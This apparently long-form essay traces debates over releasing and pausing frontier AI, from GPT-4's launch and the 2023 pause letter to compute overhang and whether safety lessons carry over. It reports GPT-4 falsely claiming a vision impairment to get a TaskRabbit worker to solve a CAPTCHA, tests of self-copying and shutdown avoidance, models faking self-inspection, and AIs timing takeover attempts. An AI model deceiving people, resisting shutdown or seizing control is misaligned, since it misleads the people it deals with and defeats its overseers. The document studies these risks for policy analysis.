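OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In one task, the model had to hire a person through the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer. ARC still found the model ineffective at copying itself and surviving independently.

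ARC reached this result on early versions of GPT-4, which it could not train further for the task. The released version was better at some of the abilities that had limited the earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would have to test the final model, with further training, before anyone could judge the danger reliably. ARC called its own testing "insufficient for many reasons", according to *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists. A longer delay before release would have given ARC time to do the missing tests, so in this case waiting could have produced more safety knowledge.

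The system card also discussed the critics' concern, which OpenAI called "acceleration risk": the danger that a launch would set off a race, weaken safety standards and hasten the arrival of powerful AI. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. It also recruited forecasters with strong records in prediction contests and asked them how different launch plans would affect the risk. They predicted that either waiting another six months or announcing the launch more quietly would reduce acceleration.

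OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the extra six-month delay. It said the decision balanced reducing risk, enabling beneficial uses and learning from deployment. Forecasters it had chosen for their accuracy had warned it about acceleration, but OpenAI did not publish the size of the effects they predicted, so it is unclear whether the delay would have slowed its rivals by days or months. OpenAI also called the forecasting method experimental.

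### Anthropic's delay of Claude

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) linked this decision to the company's wish not to speed up progress in capabilities. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

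That October, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, which compared the two companies' use of "costly signals", statements or actions that are credible because the sender would lose something by failing to follow through. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, wrote the report. They thought OpenAI had meant the GPT-4 system card to demonstrate its commitment to safety, but that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it by leading competitors to speed up or bypass their reviews. They found Anthropic's delay more convincing because the company had given up potential revenue.

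The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the report's praise for Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The comparison led to a dispute between Altman and Toner shortly before the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023.

Claude's history also shows how little one company's restraint could achieve. Anthropic had withheld its model, but according to Inside Retail, rumours of the chatbot reached Altman in mid-November 2022, and he told his staff to build one as quickly as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one person recalled thinking. The result was ChatGPT, whose launch then alarmed Google. OpenAI may have sincerely wanted to learn from ChatGPT's users, but competition seems to have determined when it launched.

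Anthropic did not turn the delay into a rule. In a discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter reported asking the company whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, Anthropic said it had no such policy and had considered Claude 3 noticeably ahead of other models at release.

### What would have happened without ChatGPT

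Several companies were already close to launching chatbots in late 2022. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, and the company was developing a chatbot. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that in a different world Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". He said the company had waited because the product "still had a lot of issues" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Inside Retail reported that OpenAI had considered releasing a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

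These accounts suggest that ChatGPT brought public chatbots forward by months. Prakash (2023) wrote that ChatGPT's debut forced Google to "rush to market", which fits Pichai's recollection. But Pichai had an interest in portraying Google as careful rather than slow, and his estimate cannot be checked because no one can know when Google would have launched without ChatGPT.

The developers were also competing before ChatGPT. According to the Barrington Hills Observer's *The race to dominate A.I* (2023), disputes among AI's early leaders repeatedly led some of them to found new laboratories, and each split pushed the companies to advance the technology faster.

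Alexander's objection depends on faster progress in capability, not just earlier product launches. ChatGPT cannot have sped up the initial training of GPT-4, because OpenAI was already testing that model in August 2022. It could have influenced later models much more, since its success gave companies a commercial reason to spend more on training. That winter's launches came too soon to show how much difference this made.

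If ChatGPT brought superintelligence forward by four months in Alexander's original twenty years, researchers would need to work only about 2% faster to make up the lost time, and experience with the chatbot could plausibly help them do that. If the investment ChatGPT attracted brought superintelligence forward by several years, they would have far more to make up. Either way, a single developer could do little by waiting, as Anthropic had discovered with Claude. The objection therefore supports the coordinated slowdown that Altman had described in February more than it supports restraint by OpenAI alone.

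## 2023 and 2024: the pause letter and the claim that a halt would end in a sudden jump

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The letter proposed a coordinated slowdown. Critics of a pause developed two arguments that Altman had only touched on in February. They argued that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study, and that computing power would accumulate during a halt and then allow a sudden jump in capability.

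### What the letter asked for

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if developers did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that made AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit the protocols.

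By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, three researchers at DeepMind, and Soares, who had criticised Altman's draft. They quoted Altman's February statement that the leading developers might at some point need to limit growth in the computing power they used for training, and added, "That point is now."

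Nine days later the Future of Life Institute clarified the proposal in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The halt would not cover AI research in general, or the use of systems already on the market. Since nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", the institute suggested limiting the total computation in a training run, which most researchers considered a good proxy for a model's power. It conceded that the new regulators, audits and liability rules it wanted would take longer than six months. It mainly hoped that competing companies would use the halt to agree on a safer way to proceed.

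### What people could still have learned during the halt

Under the letter's terms, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, offered it to more people, watched how they misused it and improved its safeguards. Schools and legislators could have continued adjusting to it. The signatories argued that a long "AI summer" with existing systems would "give society a chance to adapt".

The value of deployment is therefore a weak reason to oppose this halt. OpenAI learned about misuse of GPT-3 by watching customers use one family of models for almost two years, and that kind of learning could have continued during a halt to training. To show that the halt would do harm, its opponents had to show that developers would soon have little left to learn from existing models, or that they would learn much more from newer ones.

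Events that spring suggested that researchers still had much to learn from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. In May, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had signed the letter, gave a US Senate subcommittee an example, recorded in *Senate Hearing 118-037*. OpenAI had released plugins for ChatGPT, and Marcus said that within weeks they had led somebody to build Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave AI systems access to source code and the internet. He feared it would create cybersecurity risks. This problem came from what people built around existing models, so researchers could have studied it during the halt.

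OpenAI replied two weeks after the letter with *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), which repeated Altman's February claim that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models, and explained that these follow instructions better and are easier to steer. But GPT-4 was then its most capable model, and the public had been using it for three weeks. A six-month halt would have let researchers keep working on the best system available and delayed lessons from its successor by a few months. OpenAI's argument would be much stronger against a halt of several years, by which time researchers might have finished the more useful experiments on GPT-4.

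### Altman's answers

OpenAI did not mention the letter in its April post. It restated the learning premise, writing that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It also restated the adaptation premise, adding that firsthand experience had drawn more people into decisions about AI. It accepted that developers might sometimes need to wait longer than the six months OpenAI had spent preparing GPT-4 for release, and it wanted effective global governance so that nobody would cut corners to get ahead.

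Altman responded to the letter on 13 April, in a video appearance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023) reported that he agreed with parts of it but thought it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Gizmodo quoted him as saying that the safety bar had to rise as capabilities became more serious, and that the letter was not the best way to achieve this. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he also disclosed that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4.

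Altman gave a fuller answer at the Senate hearing on 16 May, when Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would pause development for six months. He objected to "a calendar-clock pause" because nobody had said whether developers would then stop for another six months or make up some rules. He preferred audits, adversarial testing and safety standards that a model would have to meet before training. He expected that developers would one day find something they did not understand and would need to pause, but he saw no such reason yet.

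Altman also proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence if the developer broke safety standards. Such an agency could stop a developer indefinitely, so he objected to the timing and design of this pause more than to outside authority over training.

The objection to a fixed term has some merit. The signatories set a minimum length for the halt and described the work they wanted done, but did not make the end of the halt depend on finishing it. This was a bigger problem because the institute admitted that reform would take longer. Developers could have fixed it by agreeing to resume only when the safety protocols were ready, which would have brought the letter close to Altman's alternative.

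Altman told the senators that OpenAI had no plans to begin training GPT-5 in the next six months, so the halt would have delayed little of the company's research on new frontier models before November. The limit applied only above GPT-4's level, so rivals that had not yet matched GPT-4 could have used the time to catch up. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to oppose the letter, but not a reason to expect safety research to suffer.

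When another senator asked how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough, Altman explained why it released models at all. He wanted people and institutions to gain experience while AI was "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect". He said that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once "would not go well". This argument does not address the signatories' proposal, because nobody would be building a more powerful system in secret under a halt that outsiders could verify.

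Marcus, by contrast, proposed a pause that conflicted with OpenAI's strategy. He told Hawley that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and would rather halt deployment than training. He objected to companies releasing systems to about 100 million people without outside review. Under his plan, developers could keep training stronger models but could not release them widely until reviewers accepted a safety case, a documented argument that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. People would have less chance to adapt gradually, although a developer could still learn from trials with fewer users, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

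Altman rejected the letter, but he did not think AI was harmless. On 30 May he signed a one-sentence, 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) observed that the statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised. The statement also proposed no action that OpenAI would have to take.

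### LeCun and Ng on regulating products

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, opposed the letter in a conversation that April, published on LessWrong as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. LeCun called delaying research "a new wave of obscurantism". He favored regulating AI products that endangered the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but not research itself. Ng recommended releasing a new technology gradually and in a contained way, so that its makers could watch for harm and fix it.

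An audience member asked what would justify a pause. LeCun answered that if a small trial revealed real harm, the developer should stop deploying that product. He compared AI to early cars, which had poor brakes and no safety belts until people gradually improved the brakes and added belts. His answer relies on the stopping premise, which is that serious harm will appear first on a small scale.

Ng acknowledged that this method does not work for every technology. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed on containment rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Ng thought they had been right, because a new pathogen could escape and spread. He saw no comparable danger from AI, because he thought a system that could outwit billions of people was decades or even centuries away. The signatories considered loss of control a real possibility,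 and the institute used Asilomar as its main precedent. Both sides accepted that people should contain some dangers before any accident, and they disagreed mainly about whether advanced AI was one of them.

Ng also argued from his forecast that if AGI was fifty years away, a six-month pause would make little difference to the remaining forty-nine and a half. By the same reasoning, a pause would do little damage to alignment research. Independently of the forecast, he argued that a better model than GPT-4 would improve applications in education and health care, and that a pause would delay those improvements. His timescale now looks too long. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was driving progress.

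LeCun's reasoning also conflicted with OpenAI's. He did not expect future systems to follow the design of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and he compared planning the safety of human-level AI to designing seat belts before anyone had built a car. If he was right that the design would change, lessons from deployed chatbots might not apply to human-level AI. He could still consistently oppose the pause, but not on the grounds that ChatGPT was teaching developers how to make human-level AI safe.

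Finally, Ng called the proposal unworkable because laboratories and countries were competing, and thought a government ban would be even worse. The institute considered the same competition a reason for a joint halt. It suspected that developers wanted to pause but were afraid to do so alone. If so, a public commitment by all of them would remove the competitive pressure.

### Anthropic's case for frontier research

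Anthropic published a better argument against a halt to training two weeks before the letter, in its core views on AI safety. It wrote that safety researchers must be able to work on frontier models, for four reasons:

- Some of the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles.
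- Researchers need to know how safety methods and a model's properties change as models grow.
- If large models prove very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to produce convincing evidence of it.

A developer can do all of this work in private, as Anthropic did with its first version of Claude, so the argument doesn't support launching models rapidly. It does apply directly to a ban on training beyond GPT-4, which would prevent researchers from studying problems that only a stronger model would have.

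Anthropic acknowledged that building frontier models for safety research could accelerate the technologies that worried it, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers with outdated systems. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, repeated the case for frontier research to US senators in *Jared Kaplan Statement*. During the six-month pause the letter proposed, careful developers would not have fallen behind, because they could still have trained models up to GPT-4's level while nobody moved further ahead.

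How much this mattered in 2023 depends on what researchers could have done with the models they had. Soares thought they had years of unfinished work, and Alexander's contacts were already fully occupied. But Amodei still held in 2026 that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense" because the models were too weak to show the relevant dangers. Researchers could have learned more about how GPT-4 worked internally without seeing the behaviour that most worried Anthropic. But if a pause achieves little while models are weak, the case for pausing grows as models become able to deceive people or act on their own.

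Anthropic did not rule out a halt. It wrote that if evidence showed alignment was extremely difficult, the world might need to direct its efforts to safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime". It warned that such evidence might appear suddenly and be hard to recognise. It also wrote that large models differ from small ones in sudden, unpredictable ways. That is a good reason to study large models, but it casts doubt on the continuity premise. If important properties appear without warning, a developer cannot count on lessons from one model applying to the next.

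### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

In September 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made the most complete case against a pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), she argued that a pause would weaken alignment research, make a sudden jump in capability more likely and move development to less careful countries. She considered pauses much longer than the six months the letter proposed, and several steps in her argument apply only to a pause lasting years.

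She first argued that nobody gets a complex system right on the first attempt, so researchers need feedback from observing what an AI does and trying corrections. Under a pause, they could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align "pretty well". Users could still trick GPT-4 into producing harmful material, but she considered this a failure of robustness rather than alignment, since a well-meaning human assistant can be tricked too.

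Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned how well anyone understood GPT-4. One thought that whether such models had internal goals was still an open question. Another doubted that researchers could distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that had learned to behave well only in conditions like its training. If researchers could not, they still had important work to do on GPT-4.

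Belrose claimed that alignment research needs real systems, and she cited the years before GPT-3 as evidence. Researchers then had no general-purpose system to experiment on, and in her view their theories and small experiments taught them little and sometimes misled them. This history supports her claim, but researchers in a 2023 pause would have been much better placed than in 2019 because they would have had GPT-4 and many smaller models.

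Belrose next argued that AI is easier to correct than people or animals. Researchers can read and change every number in a neural network, and the standard training algorithm calculates which small changes would most improve the model's behaviour. She thought a model could hardly hide a murderous plan from this process, because the plan would not help it earn better ratings. One reader replied that training also rewards planning and gathering knowledge, which might lead a very capable system to seek power. Belrose conceded that the question was whether good behaviour in training would carry over to new situations, and she found the evidence from language models encouraging. Her argument gives some reason for optimism about alignment, but full access to a network's internals would be just as useful to researchers studying GPT-4 during a pause.

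Belrose then argued that nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps. With gradual progress, researchers could use a well-tested system to help align its slightly stronger successor. She expected gradual progress by default, because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement than the last, and because a recent study had found that abilities that seemed to appear suddenly emerged gradually when measured better. A pause could disrupt this gradual progress by creating an overhang.

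She also thought governments were unlikely to agree on a worldwide halt, since any country that refused to join could gain economically and militarily. She predicted that if only some countries paused, the least cautious researchers would join laboratories elsewhere, illegal projects would rent computers abroad, and developers would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. As other countries caught up, politicians would face pressure to lift the pause abruptly. She opposed even a successful worldwide pause, because she thought the global institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

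Many of Belrose's opponents also wanted to avoid a pause limited to a few countries. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Rob Bensinger called for a multilateral agreement to halt large training runs. A reader of Belrose's essay suggested that a national pause could be a stopgap until countries agreed on international rules. Belrose replied that advocates could not assume an agreement would follow, and had to consider whether their policy would still be an improvement without one.

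She also placed the burden of proof on those who wanted a ban, since governments do not pause most new technologies. On LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, a reader objected that most technologies pose almost no risk of catastrophe, and thought the debate depended on whether other countries would join a pause. Belrose's predictions are plausible for a long pause that major powers refuse to join, but much less plausible for a six-month pause, which would leave little time for an illegal industry to develop or for researchers to emigrate.

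### How an overhang builds up

An overhang develops in three steps:

1. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful, and researchers find more efficient methods, so the largest training run that developers can carry out grows every year.
2. During a halt to training, developers cannot use this growth to build stronger models, so it accumulates.
3. When the halt ends, they can use the accumulated growth at once, skipping the models they would otherwise have trained along the way.

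The letter would have permitted all of this accumulation, because it restricted neither chip production nor research on smaller models.

If usable computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, and developers immediately recover *r* years of missed growth, it jumps by a factor of *g* to the power of *r*. With fourfold growth and a six-month halt, full recovery doubles usable computing power (4^0.5 = 2). The fourfold rate is an assumption, and the table shows results under other assumptions. The last column gives the remaining delay compared with uninterrupted training.

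| Illustrative case | Yearly growth | Length of halt | Missed growth recovered at once | Jump in computing power | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt | 4 times | 6 months | All | 2 times | None |
| One-year halt | 4 times | 12 months | All | 4 times | None |
| Two-year halt | 4 times | 24 months | All | 16 times | None |
| Faster growth in chip supply | 8 times | 6 months | All | 2.8 times | None |
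| Growth slows during the halt | 2 times, then 4 again | 6 months | All that accumulated | 1.4 times | 3 months |
| Developers catch up halfway | 4 times | 6 months | 3 months' worth | 1.4 times | 3 months |
| Developers never catch up | 4 times | 6 months | None | No jump | 6 months |

Historical growth rates, and so the size of the jump they imply after a pause, depend on what one measures. According to Anthropic, the computing power used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s, which would imply a 3.2-fold jump after six months. Belrose used the amount of computation a given sum buys on graphics chips, which had doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, a six-month pause would add only about 15%, a ten-year pause would produce a 16-fold jump and a twenty-year pause a 256-fold one. The ten-year jump is no larger than the increase from two uninterrupted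 years of growth at fourfold a year. Her figures leave out growth in spending and improvements in method.

A twofold jump would also be modest compared with the usual difference between successive models. If a developer trains a new flagship model once a year, fourfold annual growth gives each model four times the computing power of the last. Delaying the next model by six months would raise that to eight times. The step in capability would grow by less than this suggests, because of the diminishing returns that Belrose herself cited.

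If developers fully catch up after the halt, they end up where they would have been anyway, so the halt gains no time, and researchers have missed the chance to study the models in between. If developers make up none of the lost time, there is no jump, and every later model arrives six months late. A critic who predicts the largest possible jump can therefore also argue that the pause causes no lasting delay, but an advocate who expects a long delay has less reason to fear a jump. In practice the result would probably lie between the two, since training takes time and a developer that has skipped a generation may make mistakes that a smaller model would have revealed.

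Developers could also lift the halt gradually. If they spread the missed growth evenly over the following year, computing power would grow eightfold that year instead of fourfold. Belrose argued that even a gradual return would mean faster growth than no pause at all, and she doubted that governments would manage the return carefully. But Altman's February proposal to limit the growth of computing power could prevent the jump entirely if developers applied it when training resumed. The danger from an overhang is therefore a reason to plan how a pause ends, and it is a much stronger objection to a long pause that ends abruptly than to the pause proposed in the letter.

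### Altman's plan to make more chips

In February 2023 Altman had used the same idea to argue for building AGI soon, because there would then be "less of a compute overhang". A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking five to seven trillion dollars for a chip-making venture. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s wish on a $7 trillion star* quoted an analyst who pointed out that this was larger than the entire semiconductor industry.

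Critics thought Altman's chip plan undermined OpenAI's reasoning. *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, published in Obsolete, argued that more computing power would make the transition to AGI more dangerous by Altman's own account. If the first AGI appeared in a world with many more chips, people could run more copies of it and quickly train stronger successors, making the slow takeoff Altman wanted less likely. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, reported that Altman was dismissive of his critics in general. Altman wrote that people could work to secure the future or "write Substacks about why we are going [to] fail".

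OpenAI's defenders can reasonably answer the charge of hypocrisy by saying that a person can want AI's benefits soon and also want developers to test and release each model carefully. More chips would bring cheaper services and more medical research, and would not force anyone to skip a safety test. Chips that developers use as soon as they receive them do not create the kind of overhang that matters for a pause, because no unused chips accumulate. Developers might even discover problems earlier by scaling up their models as the hardware arrives.

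This defence does not save Altman's February 2023 argument. A large expansion of chip supply would remove the advantage he saw in reaching AGI early, even if every chip were in constant use. It would also worsen the consequences of any later pause, as the faster-growth case in the table shows. The new factories would make little difference only if AGI arrived before they started production.

The reported sum was never a settled budget, but OpenAI continued to seek vast amounts of computing power. *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion*, an article reposted by Nenni, reports that by October 2025 the company had promised to deploy 26 gigawatts of computing capacity with three chipmakers, which Citi analysts estimated would cost more than one trillion dollars. OpenAI could still defend this expansion by citing its benefits or the need to compete. But to cite the danger of accumulating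 computing power as a reason to hurry, it would now have to explain why its own purchases did not add to that danger.

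## 2025: whether lessons from today's models carry over to far more capable ones

Gradual release can teach developers how to handle powerful AI only if lessons from one model still apply to later ones. OpenAI stated this assumption explicitly in March 2025, and Google DeepMind published a more precise version the next month. Critics doubted that it would hold for the first AI system able to overpower the people overseeing it. OpenAI's experience with one safety method, reading the reasoning that its models write down, is an early test of the assumption.

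### OpenAI's "continuous world"

In its March 2025 document, OpenAI said it expected AGI to emerge gradually instead of in one jump. It called this scenario a "continuous world" and concluded that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI described the release of ChatGPT as a Rorschach test because people who expected a jump thought the launch had damaged safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

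OpenAI offered little evidence for continuity beyond noting that models had become steadily more useful over the years. It also warned that insights might not carry over fully to new training methods. This caveat was significant because OpenAI was then adopting such a method for its newest models, which reasoned in writing before they answered. It wanted to learn from their "real-world usage" how to make them safe. OpenAI hoped that more intelligent models would help align their successors, but acknowledged that nobody had yet proved this would work.

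The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted that the new view suited OpenAI's commercial strategy. That is a reason to check the premise, though it doesn't make the premise false.

Mowshowitz thought several of OpenAI's own releases, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, could count as sudden changes. He supported iterative deployment for the time being, but he worried that safety methods would later stop working. He expected failures to become much more dangerous at about the same time, because greater capability would cause both. He therefore thought the strategy was worthwhile only if developers also used it to learn when to stop.

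### Google DeepMind's approximate continuity

Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's version of the argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They assumed that general capabilities would grow fairly smoothly as developers added computing power, data and research effort. Their approach could tolerate some surprises, as long as these were rare, each affected only a narrow skill, and no model went from useless to reliable at a task in one step. A model that suddenly excelled at one thing would still be limited by its other weaknesses.

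They cited historical research, which had found that technologies rarely jumped ahead by the equivalent of a century's progress, and studies of language models, which had found that average performance was fairly predictable. One study predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the model it was predicting. Another, which extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computing power, was off by up to 20 points.

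An error of 20 points is large enough to matter for safety, and one dangerous skill can improve suddenly even when the average is predictable. Shah and colleagues replied that performance on a single task almost never rises from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling.

If Shah and colleagues are right, developers do not need a safety plan that would work for an arbitrarily powerful AI. They can prepare for the next few increases in scale, test their methods and revise them. Shah and colleagues valued iterative deployment because a model's many users will probably find abilities that its developer has missed. This is an advantage over private testing, but users who discover a dangerous ability already have access to it.

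### How steady progress can still leave too little time

Approximate continuity sets no limit on how much progress can happen in a month. Shah and colleagues thought AI systems might take over AI research and cause capabilities to jump suddenly in calendar time. They still called this continuous, because research effort would have risen just as sharply.

They illustrated the possibility with a simple growth model. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *c* a fixed stock of computing power, and suppose that AI does all the research. Then:

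dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ − β + 1)

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

The table applies the equation with λ set to 1 and an assumed first doubling time of 12 months.

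| Value of *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.9 months | 43 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days |

The first row uses an estimate from computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In other fields the median estimate was above 1, but the data were too limited to establish that *r* exceeds 1. The model also leaves out experiments, which need computing power and would slow progress, and growth in the supply of chips, which would speed it up.

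In the last row, every step is the same size. A developer that released a model at each doubling would be deploying iteratively throughout, but by the tenth doubling people would have about two weeks to get used to the new model. Shah and colleagues proposed having AI do much of the safety work too, so that analysis kept pace with progress. Researchers might then still learn from each step, if they can trust the AI doing the analysis, but this would not help a legislature that needs a year to pass a law. DeepMind's assumption therefore supports the learning premise much better than the adaptation premise.

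### When trial and error fails

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that if this process works for AI, humanity will probably survive anyway. He therefore wanted safety researchers to concentrate on the cases where it fails.

Iterative deployment fails if the problem stays hidden. Wentworth imagined a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers turn off the messages, and the program fails silently. He thought reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, had the same flaw. People reward answers that look good, so training removes the faults they notice and favours the ones they overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't clever or deceptive, although deception would make it worse.

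A problem can also appear too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people became clear only after decades of widespread use, so no laboratory trial would have revealed it. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works and spreads around the world before anyone asks whether it could be turned into a bomb. Wide release eventually reveals problems like these, but by then they affect the whole population.

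Finally, there may be no second attempt. If capability jumps suddenly, the first system to make the jump has to be safe already.

Wentworth's essay doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are, because he set out to look for the bad cases. But it helps show how far OpenAI's earlier successes can be generalised. The misuse of GPT-3 that OpenAI corrected before 2022 was visible in customers' traffic, caused limited harm and left the company free to change its rules and try again. Trial and error works best on problems like these, so OpenAI's success with them is little evidence that it would work on hidden or delayed ones.

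Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, or making AI accept correction, disagreed with Wentworth about how hopeless iteration was. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), he imagined an AI of roughly human ability that mostly accepted correction, and extremely careful staff who could read its thoughts in ordinary language. He put the chance of disaster at 25% from a jump in capability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the staff should be aiming for. Treating these risks as independent, he calculated about an 11% chance of avoiding all three (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3). He called the strategy reckless but did not think anyone could know in advance that it would fail.

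Wentworth replied that training acts on what a model does and only indirectly on how it thinks. A model rewarded for searching its own mind for faults might learn to fake the search convincingly. In his experience, people who substitute an easy measurement for a difficult one often don't measure what they think they do. Harms answered that every test a model passes is still some evidence about what it has learned. They disagree about how much such evidence is worth once a model can detect that it is being tested.

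### Yudkowsky and Soares on the first dangerous system

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known argument against relying on experience with today's models in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A passage from the book's online resources, reproduced in a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divides AI development into a "Before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and an "After", when it could do so if it preferred to.

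Researchers can safely make mistakes only before an AI has a real opportunity to take over, but their methods have to work after that point. Such an opportunity is hard to reproduce in a test. If the methods fail once the AI has it, nobody will be able to correct them. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

This argument is compatible with smooth progress and with learning a great deal from weaker models. Even if a developer released a hundred models, each only slightly more capable than the last, one would still be the first that could take over. So the continuity premise, even if true, does not by itself answer Yudkowsky and Soares. The question is how much a safety method's effectiveness changes when an AI gains that ability.

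They think a great deal could change, partly because nobody deeply understands why current methods work. Their chapter on the laboratories' approach is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (online *Resources for Chapter 11*). Pachocki of OpenAI agreed with part of this view in 2026, writing that his field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from training to new situations.

### Whether warnings would come first

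Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that the book assumes a sharp threshold between non-superintelligent and superintelligent AI. He saw the same assumption in its treatment of AI that helps with alignment research, which it presents as either too weak to be much use or too dangerous to trust. If there is a long period between these stages, developers could use moderately capable systems to study slightly stronger ones. They could also learn from partial failures, such as an AI that escapes a poorly secured network but cannot survive outside it.

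*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) models an AI as an agent making a series of choices and counts it as safe if it reliably lets itself be shut down. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that is safe in one environment stays nearly as safe after a sufficiently small change to that environment. For one class of agents, it also limits how quickly safety can decline as the change grows. The theorems do not establish that real language models meet the conditions, or that gaining the power to take over counts as a small change.

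According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares's book left open what would happen before the first superhuman system. One possibility is that an AI tries to take over too early. A commenter on Barak's review suggested that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway because it expected stronger rivals to appear later, and that a failed attempt would warn everyone else. The commenter added that an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation, which earlier attempts might not have prepared anyone for.

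Unlike a successful test, a warning therefore gives people evidence that they should stop, but not a method that will work on the next system. It is useful only if developers respond by stopping.

### Why danger can grow faster than capability

Danger may not grow smoothly even when capability does. Suppose a harmful plan requires 100 steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and a single mistake ruins the plan.

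| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A long plan that usually fails when a model gets 98% of single steps right will usually work at 99.9%, though the improvement looks minor on a test of single steps.

A developer who measures only whether whole plans succeed will see almost nothing until late in this progression, but can estimate roughly when the danger will arrive by measuring the individual steps. Smooth progress makes that forecast possible, which supports DeepMind's approach of preparing for foreseeable abilities. For a period, plans would also fail often enough to attract attention, unless the AI could estimate its own chances of success and waited for them to improve.

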